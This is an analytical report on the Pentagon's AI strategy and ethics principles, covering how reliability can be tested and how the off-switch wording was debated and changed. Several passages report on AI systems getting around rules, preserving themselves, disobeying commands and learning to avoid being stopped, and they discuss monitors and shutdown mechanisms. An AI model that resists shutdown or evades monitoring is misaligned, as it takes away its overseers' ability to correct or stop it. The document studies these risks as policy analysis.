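In the strategy's introduction, the department listed what would happen if it failed to adopt AI: obsolete weapons, weaker alliances, a lower standard of living and growing threats to free societies. The strategy has no similar list of what might happen if the department adopted AI badly. The closest is a remark in a passage about the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into people's work. The department concluded that researchers and users should work together more closely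 and the center should dissolve the "traditional sharp division between research and operations".

The strategy also called for staff to run experiments daily and learn by "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". It predicted that the most important uses of AI would come from troops in the field, far from central offices and laboratories. This was a large change for an organization whose slow testing, Lewis wrote, surprised people from Silicon Valley.

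These aims can conflict with safety in at least two ways. Engineers verify a system against a specification, but a tool that a unit puts together for itself may not have one. And when units judge their own experiments, nobody independent checks the results. In the summary, the department promised shared tools and standards, as well as standard procedures for testing the center's own projects, but it did not mention its independent operational test office.

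The department would probably answer that a small early failure serves as a test. A defense official made a similar argument in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s First AI Strategy Will Focus on Near-Term Operations — and Safety* (2019), saying that using AI in real operations forces people to take its ethics and safety more seriously. The argument has considerable merit. A quick early trial with a few soldiers might have led to a fix for Patriot's oversensitive control panel. The center's maintenance pilot also left a fair amount of room for error, since it began with Army helicopters, where mechanics could compare the software's advice with their own inspections.

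In *Building Modern Screw-Sloops* (2019), Nina Kollars and Doyle Hodges, who taught at the Naval War College, approved of starting small but objected to the assumption that failures would stay small, because a project can fail during expansion in ways that no small trial could reveal. They added that people who experiment in a hurry may not learn whether they were good or merely lucky. Even maintenance software could be dangerous in some settings. An unlikely part failure can be catastrophic on a submarine 1,000 feet down, where the crew can't get a replacement within a few hours.

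Patriot's record in 2003 supports them, because an error too rare to appear in a small trial can still kill people once many units are in use. Emergent effects are even harder to find in a trial, since they may not exist until many systems are in use.

Speed and safety were therefore compatible for cheap, reversible uses of AI, but much less so for weapons and for anything that troops would use by the thousand. The department needed a rule for deciding when to expand a small experiment, but the summary did not include one. The department has since replaced the strategy, most recently in January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* describes the latest version, which puts even more emphasis on speed.

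### How people received it

Reactions in February 2019 were mixed, and few were about engineering. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organization, thought the department was trying to answer complaints both that it was careless about AI's risks and that it was too timid about using AI. It noted that the military had promised to use AI only when it was safe but had not precisely defined what "safe" meant.

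Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios there was an "obvious tension" between the slow work of writing ethical principles and the rapid experiments the department wanted. Bryson Bort, a cybersecurity executive, made almost the same point to the National Security Institute (2019) at George Mason University. The institute's three other commentators viewed the strategy favorably, and one called it "a thoughtful approach to embracing an emerging technology". Lewis also viewed it favorably at first, and welcomed the department's strong stance that AI could have virtuous uses in war, such as reducing civilian casualties.

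Kollars and Hodges, by contrast, criticized the strategy as too cautious, arguing that its talk of small failures showed the department had little appetite for serious risk. They also doubted that the chief information officer, whose office was in charge, had enough influence to get AI adopted across the department.

By September Lewis was less satisfied. He wrote that safety could look like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics". The department had asked the board for ethical principles, and its AI center was talking about hiring ethicists, but the department had taken no comparable steps for safety. He thought the two subjects needed different experts. A philosopher can help decide what a weapon should be allowed to do, but engineers and experienced officers are needed to work out why it might hit the wrong target.

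In December the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a study that the department had commissioned. C4ISRNET's *the Pentagon lacks a coherent vision for AI* (2019) reported that RAND found the strategy lacked the baselines and metrics to assess progress. That criticism covered the whole strategy, but it matters particularly for safety, because the department could not show that its AI was having fewer accidents unless it first counted them.

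### What the Air Force added

The deputy secretary had told the armed services to write their own annexes to the strategy. The Air Force published its annex on 12 September 2019, seven weeks before the board voted on the AI principles. The annex added plans for data, staff training and commercial software, but almost nothing about safety.

The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) has five focus areas, and none of their objectives mentions testing. The annex replaces the department's heading on ethics and safety with one on "transparency and cooperation". Under it, the Air Force set a single objective, to "engage in dialogue" about the ethical, moral and legal side of military AI. It wanted to field algorithms at "risk-appropriate speed and scale" but did not explain how to judge the risk. A few of its data objectives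 could help indirectly, such as standards for training data and records of where an algorithm's outputs came from.

In the conclusion, the Air Force told everyone in the service to try to include AI "in everything we do" and said it would measure itself by its demonstrated use of technology. An appendix on choosing and prototyping projects may contain more about risk, but the Air Force withheld it.

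Lindsey Sheppard, who reviewed the annex in CSIS's *Fly-Fight-AI*, praised its support for open-source software and its guidance on budgets. Her main complaint was that the Air Force had not committed to modernizing its computers. She did not mention the lack of a testing objective.

As far as outsiders can tell, the other services did not do much better. The Navy's annex is secret and the Marine Corps restricted circulation of its own, but GAO examined nine plans related to the strategy, including those from the services. It found that none fully addressed risk and five did not address it at all. A Navy official told the auditors that the service had left risk out because it had not yet fielded enough AI to have the data.

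## What does the reliability principle require, and how much can testing prove?

The reliability principle requires the Department of Defense to state what each AI system's uses are and test it for those uses as long as it stays in service. Tests can show that a system seldom fails under the conditions tested, but usually not that failures are as rare as people would want in a system that could kill by mistake. The results also go out of date when conditions change or engineers retrain the system.

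### The wording

In the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 text, each system should have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use". The domain covers conditions as well as tasks, so testers can use it to decide what to test, and commanders can use it to see where the test results stop applying.

Within that domain, the department should test and assure each system's safety, security and robustness. A safe system does not hurt people or damage equipment by accident. A secure one resists attacks such as spoofing and attempts to corrupt its training data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that engineers use "robustness" in two senses. Some mean that small changes in the input make little difference, and others mean that even the system's worst performance is acceptable. Image software that consistently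 labeled every snow-covered tank a truck could be robust in the first sense but not the second.

The phrase "tested and assured" in the reliability principle requires assurance as well as testing. Testers measure what a system does, and assurance is the justified confidence that people draw from those measurements and other evidence, such as records of the training data. The board wanted more assurance where lives were at stake. It thought "perhaps less or even no assurance is required" if nobody's life, well-being or property was at risk, though the principle itself contains no such exception.

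The duty lasts for a system's entire life cycle, so testing has to continue in the field. The board conceded that this could make it harder to estimate the cost of keeping some AI systems in service.

When the Department of Defense adopted the principles in February 2020, it changed "domain of use" to "uses" and "robustness" to "effectiveness" without explaining either change in its announcement. Both changes probably weakened the text a little. An official could read "uses" to mean only tasks, and not the weather or terrain. "Effectiveness" is the operational testers' usual standard, and a system can accomplish its mission in most trials and still fail badly on an unusual input. The practical effect may have been small, since the 2025 guidebook still has testers examine robustness at length.

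### A domain of use on paper

Suppose the Army wants software that labels vehicles in drone video for an intelligence analyst. A written domain of use might contain the following entries, all invented here for illustration:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Mark each vehicle and label it as a car, truck, bus or armored vehicle |
| User | A trained analyst who checks each label before passing it on |
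| Camera | The daylight camera on one named model of drone |
| Height | 1,000 to 3,000 meters above the ground |
| Weather and light | Daylight, without rain, snow or heavy dust |
| Terrain | Desert and open farmland, but not cities or forest |
| Enemy measures | Ordinary camouflage nets, but not patterns designed to fool software |
| Error limit | Labels a civilian vehicle as armored less than once in 1,000 cases |
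| Excluded uses | Selecting targets, identifying people, feeding labels directly to a weapon |

Testers can compare these entries with a "data card", a short record of where the training data came from, when and why it was collected, how engineers altered it, and its known limits. If the card showed that every picture came from two summers in one desert, testers would know to test the software over farmland in winter. A "model card" gives similar information about the trained program.

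A system's error limits need to be set as carefully as the weather conditions it must work in. The Department of Defense gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high chance of catching an attack, training will penalize missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. Software engineers can't decide by themselves how many false alarms a commander would accept to avoid one missed attack.

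Even a careful list of operating conditions can mislead, because machine learning systems can fail at scattered points well inside the stated limits. Engineers describe an aircraft's safe limits as ranges of altitude, speed and weather. Its behavior mostly changes smoothly inside those ranges, and engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. In most cases, machine learning has no comparable theory. The vehicle software might work at 1,900 and 2,100 meters but fail at 2,000 because of a chance feature of its training pictures. Testers who found the failure might not be able to reproduce it, because they could not recreate exactly the same image.

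### What a clean test proves

Suppose the software has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p* need enough trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

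(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

A failure rate limit of 1 in 100 requires 299 trials without a failure. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995, and 1 in a million requires about 3 million.

A good system can fail this test too. If the limit is 1 error in 1,000 uses, software that errs once in 10,000 has only a tenth of the allowed error rate, but it would still have about a 26% chance of failing by making at least one error in 2,995 trials. Testers could decide in advance to allow one error, but they would then need about 4,740 trials for the same confidence.

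Engineers usually state a failure rate per hour for a system that runs continuously, and the same reasoning applies. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 340 years.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They were writing about programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors, for which engineers often wanted a failure probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours on average before it failed. Even with 10,000 copies running, testers could expect to wait 114 years to see one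 failure.

They also examined two common ways around the problem. In one, engineers fix errors as they find them, plot the improvement and project it forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. But if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the one-in-a-billion goal, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years at ten inputs a second.

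The other approach is to have several programs do the same job and vote. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million uses. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments cannot confirm independence at such low failure rates, and that some experiments had already cast doubt on it. Two image programs trained on the same pictures would probably make errors on many of the same images.

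The testing time was manageable in only one case, when a system rarely receives new inputs and testers can run it much faster than in real life. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure fell from more than a million years to about 16 months.

Testers can run image software on thousands of stored pictures in minutes, but finding suitable pictures and establishing what they show is hard. Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

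Later specialists largely agreed about the limits of testing. Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical tests for software but recognizes that demonstrating extremely high reliability with them is very difficult.

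Most military AI does not need to meet a one-in-a-billion standard, and 2,995 good trials would be valuable evidence that an analyst's labeling tool is reliable. Reliability is much harder to demonstrate in air defense. For Patriot in 2003, even one mistake per million observations would have been too many, and testers would have needed 3 million independent observations of friendly aircraft to show that the rate was lower. Several batteries watching the same plane would not count as independent trials, because a fault in the plane's identification equipment could mislead them all.

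### How the calculation breaks down

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, sample the conditions of actual use, and test the same system that people will use. Testers must also be able to recognize a failure, and the system must not behave differently because it is being tested.

Testers can easily violate independence by accident. For example, they might count 3,000 video frames as enough trials for a 1-in-1,000 limit, when at 30 frames a second those frames might show a single truck for 100 seconds. If the software recognizes the truck in the first frame, it will probably recognize it in the rest, so the test amounts to little more than one trial.

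Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. When the test pictures resemble the training ones, such a shift violates the assumption that the test conditions match those in use. Suppose the vehicle software errs once in 10,000 cases in the desert and once in 50 over snow. It could easily pass a test in the desert, and the result would be accurate for desert use. If the Army then used it over snow a fifth of the time, its overall error rate would be about 4 in 1,000, four times the limit.

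The Defense Innovation Board listed distributional shift among the challenges for reliable AI. In a footnote, the Board defined it narrowly as a problem for a system that keeps learning and picks up unwanted behavior in a new environment. The shift can also affect software that stopped learning before deployment, as the snow example shows.

After retraining, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. If engineers add snow pictures and train the software again, the old trials don't establish the new version's error rate, and its performance in the desert might even get worse. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns operational testers that training can also produce different models from the same data on different runs. Rerunning all the old tests only shows how the new version handles the old cases.

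Retraining can also undermine independence if engineers repeatedly check new versions against the same test and keep the one that does best. If they try 20 versions that each fail on average once in 1,000 uses, and the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 2,995-trial test by luck. Real versions would share many errors, which would lower that figure, but the best result would still partly reflect luck.

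### What the board and MITRE conceded

The Defense Innovation Board acknowledged that traditional testing, verification and validation were "insufficient" for some learning systems, partly because defining their domain of use "can be incredibly difficult". This is awkward for the reliability principle, which depends on a well-defined domain.

The board worried most about programs that go on learning after deployment. The department would have to verify them while they were running, which could complicate the legal and policy reviews that approve a weapon before its use. Some programs that make predictions would also be hard to verify, because there might be no known right answer to compare with their output. Even programs that had stopped learning needed new verification methods. The board feared that errors would accumulate across many systems if the department sent new data to models in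 the field without checking it automatically.

The board was most pessimistic about systems made up of other AI systems. It said testers should examine how the parts interact and what happens when one fails, but added that this "may in fact be impossible". There are too many situations to test or simulate, and nobody can reproduce a changing, unpredictable environment accurately enough. If ten features of a situation, such as light and speed, can each take five values, one system faces almost 10 million combinations. Two systems, each with its own set of features, face about 95 trillion joint combinations.

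An appendix by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, gave a more practical account of what was missing. MITRE concluded that the department's infrastructure and processes were "not yet equipped" for testing AI on a large scale. Its main findings concerned tools, data and people:

- **Tools.** The department lacked tools to validate machine-learning models. Most of the existing work concerned software that classifies objects or assists troops, and many other AI projects had few test tools or none.
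- **Early research.** No central Pentagon organization seemed to have a program for basic research on AI testing. Promising tools that reached the prototype stage often got no further.
- **Data.** Testers needed large and relevant sets of data, but the military does not control all the places where it operates. Old computers and separate classified networks made the data it did have harder to use.
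- **People.** Military test teams would not know a model as well as its builders did and would need software to help them understand its behavior.

MITRE thought the department could borrow some, but not all, of technology companies' tools and methods. Companies often release a new model to some customers and compare its results with the old model's. A poor film recommendation does little harm, but MITRE warned that using the same method in the military would expose troops to unnecessary risk. It recommended more money for basic research on testing, shared data standards and datasets with known right answers for real military problems.

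MITRE also cited Butler and Finelli, but only to support the point that complex software becomes harder to test as reliability requirements rise. Its review was quick and did not fully survey the armed services' own test programs. But the review is consistent with the board's admissions, and together they show that the board knew it was recommending a standard the department could not yet meet for many learning systems.

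### Simulation, red teams and monitoring

The Defense Innovation Board hoped that several other methods would help. Simulation is the most obvious, because a computer can produce a million scenes overnight, including ones too dangerous or rare to stage. But a million trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is low in the simulator. If the simulated snow looks too smooth, vehicle software may pass there and fail on a real snowy field. Testers therefore have to compare simulated results with live ones, which they can do only for conditions they can test live.

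The Department of Defense warns that standard test plans tend to overestimate how predictable machine learning is. Such plans sample selected conditions and rely on behavior changing smoothly between them. A red team tries to make the system fail in those gaps. Any failure it finds is strong evidence of a problem. If it finds none, testers have learned something about how hard failures are to find, but they can't use the result in the 3/*p* formula because the red team did not sample its cases from ordinary use.

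In a sequential test, each result helps testers choose the next trial. If the software is slow to identify a truck in long shadows, they can try longer shadows, then a different truck. This can reveal a weakness in far fewer trials than a fixed plan would need. Testing in stages can also expose a poor system early, since software that fails once in 20 uses has a 95% chance of failing at least once within about 60 ordinary trials. It does not reduce the number of trials needed to prove that a good system fails less than once in a million uses.

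Formal methods, which use mathematical proof, can sometimes establish more than trials can. For some trained models, engineers can calculate a limit on the worst error over a range of inputs. They might prove, for example, that no change below a certain size to a particular picture will alter the label the model gives it. However, a proof requires a precise mathematical description of the property being proved, and nobody has one for whether a picture shows a civilian truck.

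Monitoring systems in service avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, since the conditions are real. The board suggested automatically checking fielded systems with hypothetical cases for bias, brittleness or shift. Monitoring can also show that incoming pictures no longer resemble the training data before anyone notices a mistake. But a rare failure may do its damage before the monitor records it. Someone also still has to find out which labels were wrong, and a missile battery may not allow the time for this that an analyst's tool does.

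These methods work best together, when the stakes of using a system rise slowly. The Army could search for failures in simulation, confirm them in flight tests, give the software to a few analysts who check every label, and widen its use as evidence accumulated. That would support a claim of moderate reliability in familiar conditions, but not one of near-perfect reliability in all conditions.

### Newer guidance

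Department of Defense guidance now addresses many of the board's concerns. The operational test office's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, deals with the problem of engineers tuning a system to its test. Developers and testers may share one set of test data, but the manual requires a second set that developers never see. This second set must share no examples with the training data and should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

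The manual also covers changes after fielding. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, and testers must be able to detect quickly when incoming data drifts from the data the system was trained on. Live-fire testing once meant shooting at tanks, but it now includes attacks on an AI system's data and attempts to deceive the system.

Two months later, the Department of Defense wrote in its developmental testing guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing was "no longer feasible for many AI components". It asked test teams to get involved while engineers were still choosing data and setting requirements, and to measure average and worst-case performance separately.

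Outside specialists have mostly recommended the same approach. In CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), Josh Wallin called for rigorous ways to check AI and autonomous systems against technical best practice and military policy. In the MITRE briefing *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (2025), Pomales and Charnetzki urged the department to treat testing as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life cycle rather than as a single event. The board had argued much the same in 2019.

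The harder question is whether the department has time for testing. Morgan Dwyer raised that question in CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, within weeks of the board's vote. The same board had recently advised the department to develop software as fast as possible and to replace strict requirements with loose lists of desired features, but testers need requirements to test against. Dwyer wanted the department to work out whether it would sacrifice speed or testing, when, and who would decide.

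### Testing language models

Large language models, which generate text in answer to almost any request, are harder to hold to the reliability principle than image software is. The vehicle labeler has one task, while a language model might summarize a maintenance log, write code and suggest targets, and may have abilities that even its developers did not expect. The Department of Defense said in its 2025 guidebook that testers may have to find out which other tasks such a model can do reliably, as well as how well it does the assigned one. It described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". The operational test manual excluded generative AI until better procedures were available.

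Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through a targeting platform, to help generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. They argue that "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete because models now do many jobs and change constantly.

They also cite HalluLens, a benchmark published in April 2025, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Companies have since replaced many of those models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. Even so, a zero-failure test may be the wrong tool, because a model that is wrong 27% of the time has about a 96% chance of making an error within ten questions. Testers would learn more by estimating how often a model errs on each kind of task and whether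 users notice.

Even a low error rate produces many errors when many people use the software. The Pentagon's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If each user asked one question a day and the models got 1 in 1,000 wrong, they would produce about 1,700 wrong answers a day. Most would be harmless, but a test that treats every error alike can't show how many would be harmful.

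*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. Security is only one of the three properties in the principle, and a model can keep its data safe while giving wrong answers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, announced a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Models should then be less likely to score well just because the questions were in their training data. A high score would still be weak evidence of how well a model performs military tasks that the data did not cover.

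The obvious way to satisfy the principle is to approve a model for particular tasks rather than for general use. The department could define "summarizing helicopter maintenance logs" as a domain of use, collect real logs and have mechanics check the summaries. If each check took five minutes, 2,995 checks would take about 250 hours, which a small team could manage in a month. Fifty such tasks would take about 12,500 hours, and much of the work would have to be repeated for the next model.

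Current policy leaves little room for thorough testing. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the department is supposed to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and a new board can waive testing rules that the law does not require. Kane and Chaudhry supported removing many of the old barriers but thought the 30-day rule would defeat its own purpose, because troops would learn to distrust models whose failures nobody had studied. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance one of its four pillars but, by their account, did not name an office to do the work or direct any money to it.

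## How was the off-switch requirement worded, and why did it change?

The Defense Innovation Board revised the wording of its governability principle at its meeting on 31 October 2019 before approving it. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, wanted a guarantee that a person could switch off a misbehaving system, and the board added the words "human or automated" as a compromise. The Department of Defense removed those words in February 2020 and gave no reason in its written announcement.

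### Three versions

Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) printed the draft wording along with the change, and GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* quotes the same draft. The table splits the principle into its parts, in order:

| Part | Draft | Voted, 31 October 2019 | Adopted, 24 February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | "DoD AI systems should be designed and engineered" | Unchanged | "The Department will design and engineer AI capabilities" |
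| Purpose | "to fulfill their intended function while possessing the ability to" | Unchanged | "to fulfill their intended functions while possessing the ability to" |
| Prevention | "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption," | Unchanged | "detect and avoid unintended consequences," |
| Off switch | "and disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | "and for human or automated disengagement or deactivation of deployed systems" | "and the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |
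| Trigger | "that demonstrate unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Unchanged | "that demonstrate unintended behavior" |

Read literally, the draft required the AI system itself to do the disengaging. Breaking Defense read it as a call for military AI that could diagnose its own faults and shut down whatever was causing them, and objected that no existing AI was that aware of itself or its surroundings. Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the board, told reporters that the draft already allowed a person to disengage the system. The wording supports either reading, which was a good reason to change it.

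### The debate over the human switch

The AI principles had half an hour on the agenda. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", with seven of the twelve voting members doing most of the talking. Hillis took part by telephone, and technical difficulties made the exchange harder. The minutes don't record what anyone argued, but reporters quoted several members.

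Hillis said he had seen AI systems get around his rules and sometimes act to preserve themselves. Defense Daily (2019) quotes him calling this "the most problematic aspect about them", because designers have great difficulty predicting it. If designers cannot foresee what a system will do, they cannot list every action it should be forbidden to take. Hillis therefore wanted the board to state explicitly that all of the department's AI systems should have a reliable way to be deactivated "by a human if it's required".

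The press accounts do not identify the systems he had in mind, so it is hard to judge how much his experience applies to military systems. His view has some backing in the board's supporting document, which lists "the ability of the system to modify itself" among the causes of failure that designers and users should understand.

His argument is a reason to want a human switch as well as an automatic one, but it does not show that a human switch would be enough. A person might notice something wrong that an automatic cutoff can miss because its programmers never thought of it. But people are slow, and like the Patriot crews they may trust the computer too much. A system that was good at preserving itself might also give its operator no sign of trouble.

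Eric Schmidt, the chairman, proposed a compromise that allowed a human or an automatic system to deactivate the AI. This included the word "human", as Hillis wanted, but arguably did not guarantee that a human could turn the AI off, because a system with only an automatic cutoff could still satisfy the text.

Michael McQuade, the vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, who had presented the principles to the board, told reporters afterwards that the language was neutral on whether a person, ordinary software or another AI controlled the switch. He wanted a way to detect that a system was doing something unintended and to stop it. Medin was thinking of fairly simple devices, such as conventional software with fixed rules that monitors the AI, or hardware that makes certain actions physically impossible. Medin said the word "deactivate" had already covered deactivation by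 a person, but Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there".

Klare reported that some members thought the draft left too much to chance. Klare's colleagues at the Arms Control Association had asked the board for automatic deactivation of autonomous weapons that lose contact with their operators. A human switch cannot provide this, because a person who has lost the radio link to a drone cannot order it to stop. The phrase "human or automated" allowed both this request and Hillis's but required neither.

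Schmidt sounded closer to Hillis when he spoke about control in general. Federal News Network quotes him saying that the department should not cross the line into violating the notion of "a human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the system's decisions. Yet the board conceded in its supporting document that people could not be in the loop all the time, given the cost and the number and speed of the interactions. It held that people remain responsible for a system even when nobody is watching it closely.

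### Footnote 85

The Defense Innovation Board did not want to require that people be able to disable every AI system completely, and explained why in footnote 85 of the supporting document. It acknowledged that AI systems might behave differently from conventional machines, for instance by reacting to one another as trading programs did in the flash crash. The board wrote that it was "worth discussing" whether the Defense Department should design AI that could be disabled completely. But it added that the department already had non-AI systems that it "cannot turn off or call back after a certain point", and that a stricter requirement for AI "could constrain the Department".

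The board then conceded that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". It said it framed the principle the way it did because of this mix of considerations.

The board did not name any of the existing systems, but a ballistic missile would be one example, since nobody can recall it after launch. The comparison is reasonable for an AI weapon with a short flight and a target that a person has already chosen. A missile that uses image recognition only to steer toward a particular ship in its last ten seconds has little time to do anything surprising. A radio link for calling it off might even make it less safe, because an enemy could try to jam or hijack the link.

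The comparison is much weaker for a drone that spends six hours looking for targets. The drone may make hundreds of choices after the last human input, while a ballistic missile does not choose a new target in flight. The board could have required a working off switch for the drone without requiring one for the missile. Since an ordinary missile cannot learn to ignore an order, the board's own worry about disobedience is a reason to hold AI to a stricter standard.

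The board qualified the principle elsewhere in the document too. It wanted designers to make systems safe to interrupt "where appropriate". It also wanted systems to detect when they had left their domain of use and then halt or ask a person for guidance, but it considered this less important for mature, low-risk applications.

The board's explanation of the principle included a stricter rule that the principle itself left out. The board wrote that if deploying a system to its full extent might lead to unintended harmful outcomes, the department "should not use that system". This rule would address much of the worry about weapons that nobody can recall, because an official who could not rule out serious harm would not be allowed to use the weapon. The department did not add the rule in 2020 either.

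### What the department changed in 2020

When the Department of Defense adopted the five principles, it changed "should" to "will" in each one. The stronger verb mostly reflects a change of author, from the advisers to the department itself. The new wording required the department to act, but the announcement set no deadline and no penalty for failing to do so.

The wording changed from "harm or disruption" to "consequences", a broader term that also covers harmless and even welcome surprises. The board had already extended "harm" in this principle beyond injury to people. Footnote 84 included damage to the department's technical infrastructure, its communications and its ability to conduct operations or make decisions. No engineer can build a system that detects every unintended consequence, so somebody has to decide which ones count, and "harm" was a clearer guide for that decision.

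The loss of "human or automated" is harder to assess because "or" was ambiguous. If every system had to allow both kinds of shutdown, the department dropped a requirement for a human switch. If either kind was enough, it dropped only an explicit reminder that a person might be the one to act. The second reading is more likely, since Schmidt offered the phrase as a compromise and McQuade called it neutral. Under either reading, the adopted wording is close to the draft that Hillis found inadequate, and it is again unclear whether the AI, its operators or the department as a whole must be able to switch a system off.

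"Escalatory" had also been strictly redundant, since "or other behavior" already covered any behavior, but it gave engineers a specific behavior to look for. Klare considered this principle especially important to arms control specialists because it affected whether commanders could prevent unintended escalation in a crisis, above all a nuclear one. The department may simply have thought the word odd in a rule that also applied to maintenance and personnel software.

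Other edits followed the same pattern. The department changed "human beings" to "DoD personnel" in the first principle and cut the reference to bias that would cause "harm to persons" from the second. As a result, neither "human" nor "harm" appears in the five adopted principles.

In its announcement, the department credited the board's recommendations but did not mention altering them. The closest thing to an official reason is a remark by Jack Shanahan, the AI center's director. According to PBS, he explained that the department had kept the wording broad on purpose, because detailed rules might go out of date and tie soldiers' hands. "Tech adapts. Tech evolves," he said. He was talking about the principles in general, and PBS did not connect his remark to any particular edit.

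His explanation fits most of the changes fairly well. "Consequences" is broader than "harm or disruption", and a rule that does not say who operates the switch will still apply after more changes in technology than one that does. His explanation fits less well with an edit to the first principle. The board had made people responsible for the development, deployment, use and "outcomes" of AI, and the department kept the first three but deleted "outcomes". Responsibility for outcomes does not go out of date, so the department may have acted partly to limit what it could be blamed for.

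The department seems to have wanted general wording that gave it flexibility. It may have specifically wanted to avoid promising a human switch, perhaps because some defensive weapons have to react faster than people can, but there is no direct evidence of this, and the board's text had not clearly promised one either. Editing could explain a few of the changes, but probably not all of them. The board had little reason to complain, since it had written that the principles were not meant to restrict the department's capabilities.

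Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told PBS she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". She also objected that "appropriate", the word the first principle uses to describe the judgment people must exercise, was open to many interpretations.

### What counts as unintended?

The word "unintended" is at least as open to interpretation as "appropriate". Suppose an unmanned patrol boat leaves its assigned area to follow a fishing vessel. Its designers may have intended this, because they programmed it to keep suspicious craft in sight. The sailor supervising it may not have expected it, and the admiral who ordered the patrol may never have considered the possibility. Hillis judged behavior by "the intent and goals of the designer", whereas the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons focused more on the intentions of commanders and operators. The adopted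 principle does not specify whose intention matters, or who decides when the people involved disagree.

The wording also sets no threshold for when unintended behavior justifies switching a system off. Every mistake is unintended in some sense. If software labels 5,000 vehicles a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes about five mistakes a day, and nobody would want to switch it off each time. The board offered a partial standard in its supporting document, where it said that systems must be governable when they move outside their domain of use. An operator could then compare what a system was doing with a written list of tasks and conditions. But the department's change from "domain of use" to "uses" made that comparison less precise. A system can also misbehave badly while doing an approved task in approved conditions.

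Medin expected the hardest questions to come from cyber operations. The effects of software used there can spread through linked systems, and the department cannot limit their scope as it can limit a weapon's range. By the time anyone recognized an effect as unintended, turning off the original program might not undo it.

The governability principle does not say how fast a shutdown must be, though an air-defense crew has far less time to act than a mechanic using maintenance software. The stock market's trading halts were a useful model because regulators set the price limits in advance, so nobody has to argue during a crash about what counts as abnormal. In its discussion of human responsibility, the board suggested comparable limits for military AI, such as a cap on the type or amount of force a system may use, but did not write them into the governability principle.

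All three versions require that people be able to deactivate a system, but none requires them to do it. McQuade, however, told reporters that when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, "you have to deactivate it".

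## How could a system be caught misbehaving and switched off?

Engineers can set measurable limits for an AI system, have a simple, separate program check whether the system stays within them, and give the system a safe action to take when it reaches one. This works well for limits such as where a drone may fly, but badly for harm that nobody thought to describe. When faults are rare, most alarms will be false. Some systems can also learn to avoid being stopped, a problem that theorists have solved only in special cases.

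### One drone, four steps

Suppose the Army sends an armed drone to watch a supply road for six hours. Its image software finds vehicles and follows them. To meet the governability principle, the Army would need to do four things, shown here with invented figures:

1. **Define intended behavior.** The drone must stay inside a box 30 kilometers long and 10 wide. Its weapon stays locked unless an operator has approved the target in the last 60 seconds.
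2. **Detect a departure.** An onboard computer checks the drone's position and weapon every second. One afternoon the drone follows a truck toward the edge of the box.
3. **Decide what to do.** Either the computer acts at a preset distance from the edge, or an operator judges whether the truck is worth following.
4. **Move to a safe state.** The weapon locks, and the drone turns back and circles a preset point until the operator gives it new orders.

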